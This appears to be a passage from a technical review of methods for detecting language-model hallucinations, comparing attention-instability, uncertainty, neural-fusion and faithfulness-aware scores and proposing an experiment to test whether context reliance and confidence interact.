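If a token's attention had a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, r would be 0.5 and the token would contribute 0.41. The second uncertainty, B, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the model's default answer, divided by the average length of the sampled answers. Apart from its sign, the hallucination score is (A + 0.005) × B.

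The table gives the AUROC of each part for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention instability (A) | 0.832 | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Output uncertainty (B) | 0.782 | 0.841 | 0.777 | 0.761 |
| Product | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.781 |

The product beats the better of its two parts by 0.003 to 0.023. It ranks answers exactly as the sum ln(A + 0.005) + ln B would, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order. The improvement therefore shows that two features are better than one, but it isn't evidence of an interaction between them. It doesn't show a benefit from disagreement either, since the score is highest when both uncertainties are high.

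A also does not measure reliance on the context. If a passage received the same small amount of attention in all ten samples, A would be low even though the answer hardly depended on the passage. High instability may only mean that the ten answers differ, which would make A partly another sampling method.

The product's AUROC averaged 0.813 across three models and four datasets, compared with 0.795 for a method that measures how much hidden states vary between samples. Huang and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if the similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's was below 0.9. When labels were based on word overlap instead, a trained hidden-state classifier outperformed the product for Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four datasets, for instance 0.872 against 0.760 on SQuAD. The product's advantage is that it needs no labeled examples.

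### Fusing signals in a neural network

A neural network can learn interactions without anyone specifying them. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a network the log-probability, entropy and hidden state at each token of an answer. The network averages the log-probabilities and the entropies, runs the hidden states through filters that respond to patterns across neighboring tokens, and learns how much weight to give each of the three summaries for a particular answer. The answering model supplied the training labels by judging its own answers against the references. On 284 human-labeled answers, the network's AUROC was 0.874.

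The most useful baseline is a logistic classifier trained on the same features, because it has the same information but can't use interactions. These are the AUROCs for both:

| Model | Passage in prompt | SQuAD: logistic | SQuAD: HaluNet | TriviaQA: logistic | TriviaQA: HaluNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No | 0.804 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 0.922 |
| | Yes | 0.748 | 0.839 | 0.854 | 0.893 |
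| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.753 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.894 |
| | Yes | 0.707 | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.856 |

In all four comparisons, the network improves more on the logistic classifier when the prompt contains a passage. This would be expected if the meaning of an internal signal depended on how the model used the passage, but the comparison can't identify an interaction between context reliance and confidence because no input to the network measures reliance. A simpler explanation is that the network also reads hidden states in sequence. Tong and colleagues found that it did worse when they averaged the hidden states instead, and a confident copying error may be easier to recognize from a short stretch of an answer than from an average over the whole answer.

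Tong and colleagues also use integrated gradients to attribute the risk score to the answer's tokens. In one example, the question asks in what state suppliers ship oxygen in bulk. The passage says it travels as a liquid, but the model answers with a temperature and pressure that appear nearby. The detector gives this answer a risk of 0.909, and the wrong phrase contributes strongly to that score. These attributions could direct a reader to the doubtful part of an answer. But Tong and colleagues point out that the attributions explain the detector rather than the model that wrote the answer. They present only a few examples and don't test whether using them improves detection.

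### Confidence in citations

There is little need to measure confidence and attribution separately if confidence reliably shows whether a model has identified its evidence. *VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using models that read both text and images. Each model received a table, a question and the correct answer, and was asked which cells supported the answer. In a separate task, the models answered the questions themselves. The results table shows averages for four models with about 4 billion parameters each, over three prompt styles.

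| Table format | Correct answers | Correct citations | Confidence from probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown text | 55% | 26% | 74% | 65% |
| JSON text | 55% | 1% | 57% | 49% |
| Image | 49% | 34% | 71% | 81% |

The confidence figures refer to the citations, and they are far too high. This is most obvious for JSON (a nested text format), where almost every citation was wrong.

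The paper summarizes the relationship with an alignment score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy. The averages were between 0.50 and 0.62, lower than the score of at least 0.75 that a model would get by always reporting 50% confidence. But confidence can be informative even when the alignment score is low. If a quarter of the citations were right, and a model were 80% confident in those and 70% confident in the rest, its alignment would be 0.62 although its confidence perfectly separated right citations from wrong ones. A high score also doesn't show that confidence is informative. The highest score, 0.88, came from a model that got 1% of its JSON citations right and had an average confidence of only 28%.

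Alqurnawi and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't reliably indicate attribution quality. Their results support this for the raw confidence values, but it would take an AUROC to show whether confidence can rank citations. The study doesn't measure g, because the citations are corroborative rather than contributive. Both confidence measures come from the model's output, so a probe on its hidden states might do better.

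### The closest existing tests

Hallucination detectors for retrieval systems come closer to combining g and c. *InterpDetect* (2025) trains a classifier on context and memory scores like ReDeEP's, and finds that hallucinated responses use less of the context. *LUMINA* (2025) reports that combining a context score with an internal-knowledge score detects hallucinations on RAGTruth better than either score alone. Both results show that using two features is valuable, but the second feature measures how much the model draws on stored knowledge, not how likely its answer is to be right.

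Brink and colleagues found that errors are more common when an answer comes from the wrong source. This is a different mismatch, between the source a model used and the source it needed.

A method called FRANQ has an interaction built in. It comes from *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025). Let f be the estimated probability that a claim is faithful to the retrieved text. FRANQ uses one confidence score, u₁, for faithful claims and another, u₀, for unfaithful ones, and combines them as

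f·u₁ + (1 − f)·u₀

FRANQ multiplies faithfulness by confidence, so the effect of each depends on the other. Its best-calibrated version beat XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees trained on the same features, on two of four scores (0.695 against 0.579, and 0.553 against 0.402). The two methods scored nearly the same on the other two.

But decision trees can learn interactions too, so this comparison shows that FRANQ's formula is useful, not that an interaction improves on using g and c separately. The value f comes from AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports another, so a claim the model remembered can have a high f despite a low g if the retrieved text happens to agree with it.

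A limited search found no study that measures context reliance and internal confidence separately and then tests whether their interaction improves detection beyond using both. The claim that the gap between them adds information therefore appears untested, and gains from combining the signals are not evidence for it.

### A test that would decide it

A direct test would control both what the model knows and what the passage contains. Researchers could identify known and unknown facts by questioning the model without a passage, as Brink and colleagues did, or fine-tune it on invented facts. They would then pair each question with a correct, an irrelevant and a misleading passage. The table gives the likely outcome in each case.

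| Does the model know the fact? | Passage | Reliance | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Low | High | Right |
| Yes | Irrelevant | Low | High | Right |
| Yes | Misleading | Varies | Varies | Wrong if it follows the passage |
| No | Correct | High | High | Right |
| No | Irrelevant | Low | Low | Wrong |
| No | Misleading | High | High | Wrong |

A model that knows nothing about Clara Wendt will probably repeat "Graz" from a correct passage and "Linz" from a false one, relying on each passage equally and with equal confidence. If so, no formula that uses only g and c can distinguish the two answers. The interaction could help more when a misleading passage contradicts something the model knows, because the conflict might lower its confidence.

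Reliance should be the effect of removing the whole passage, so that repeated sentences can't hide one another. Confidence should come from a correctness probe trained on other questions. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand whether an error means a false answer or an unfaithful one. They could then compare three classifiers:

- one that uses c alone
- one that uses both g and c, and allows the risk to follow a curve in each
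- one that also includes an interaction between them

Comparing the first two would show whether reliance adds information beyond confidence. It might not, because Brink and colleagues could read an answer's source from hidden states, and a correctness probe may already use the same information. The curves matter because g and c may be correlated. If they are, and risk falls steeply as confidence rises from a low level and then flattens out, the product cg can fit that curve even when g and c don't interact.

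All three classifiers should receive answer length as an input and be tested on datasets not used in their training. Results should be reported separately for each dataset and each kind of passage.

AUROC alone isn't enough, as the first invented table shows. Log loss would be a better main measure, because it penalizes a classifier for giving a low probability to what happened. Even the strong interaction in that table lowers the average log loss only from 0.410 to 0.405. About 180 answers in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% significance level, but an interaction half as large would need roughly four times as many answers.

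If the interaction lowered the log loss on new datasets for every kind of passage, the relationship between the signals would add information that the separate signals don't contain. If it helped with correct and irrelevant passages but made predictions worse with misleading ones, a detector would have to check whether a passage was misleading before using the interaction.
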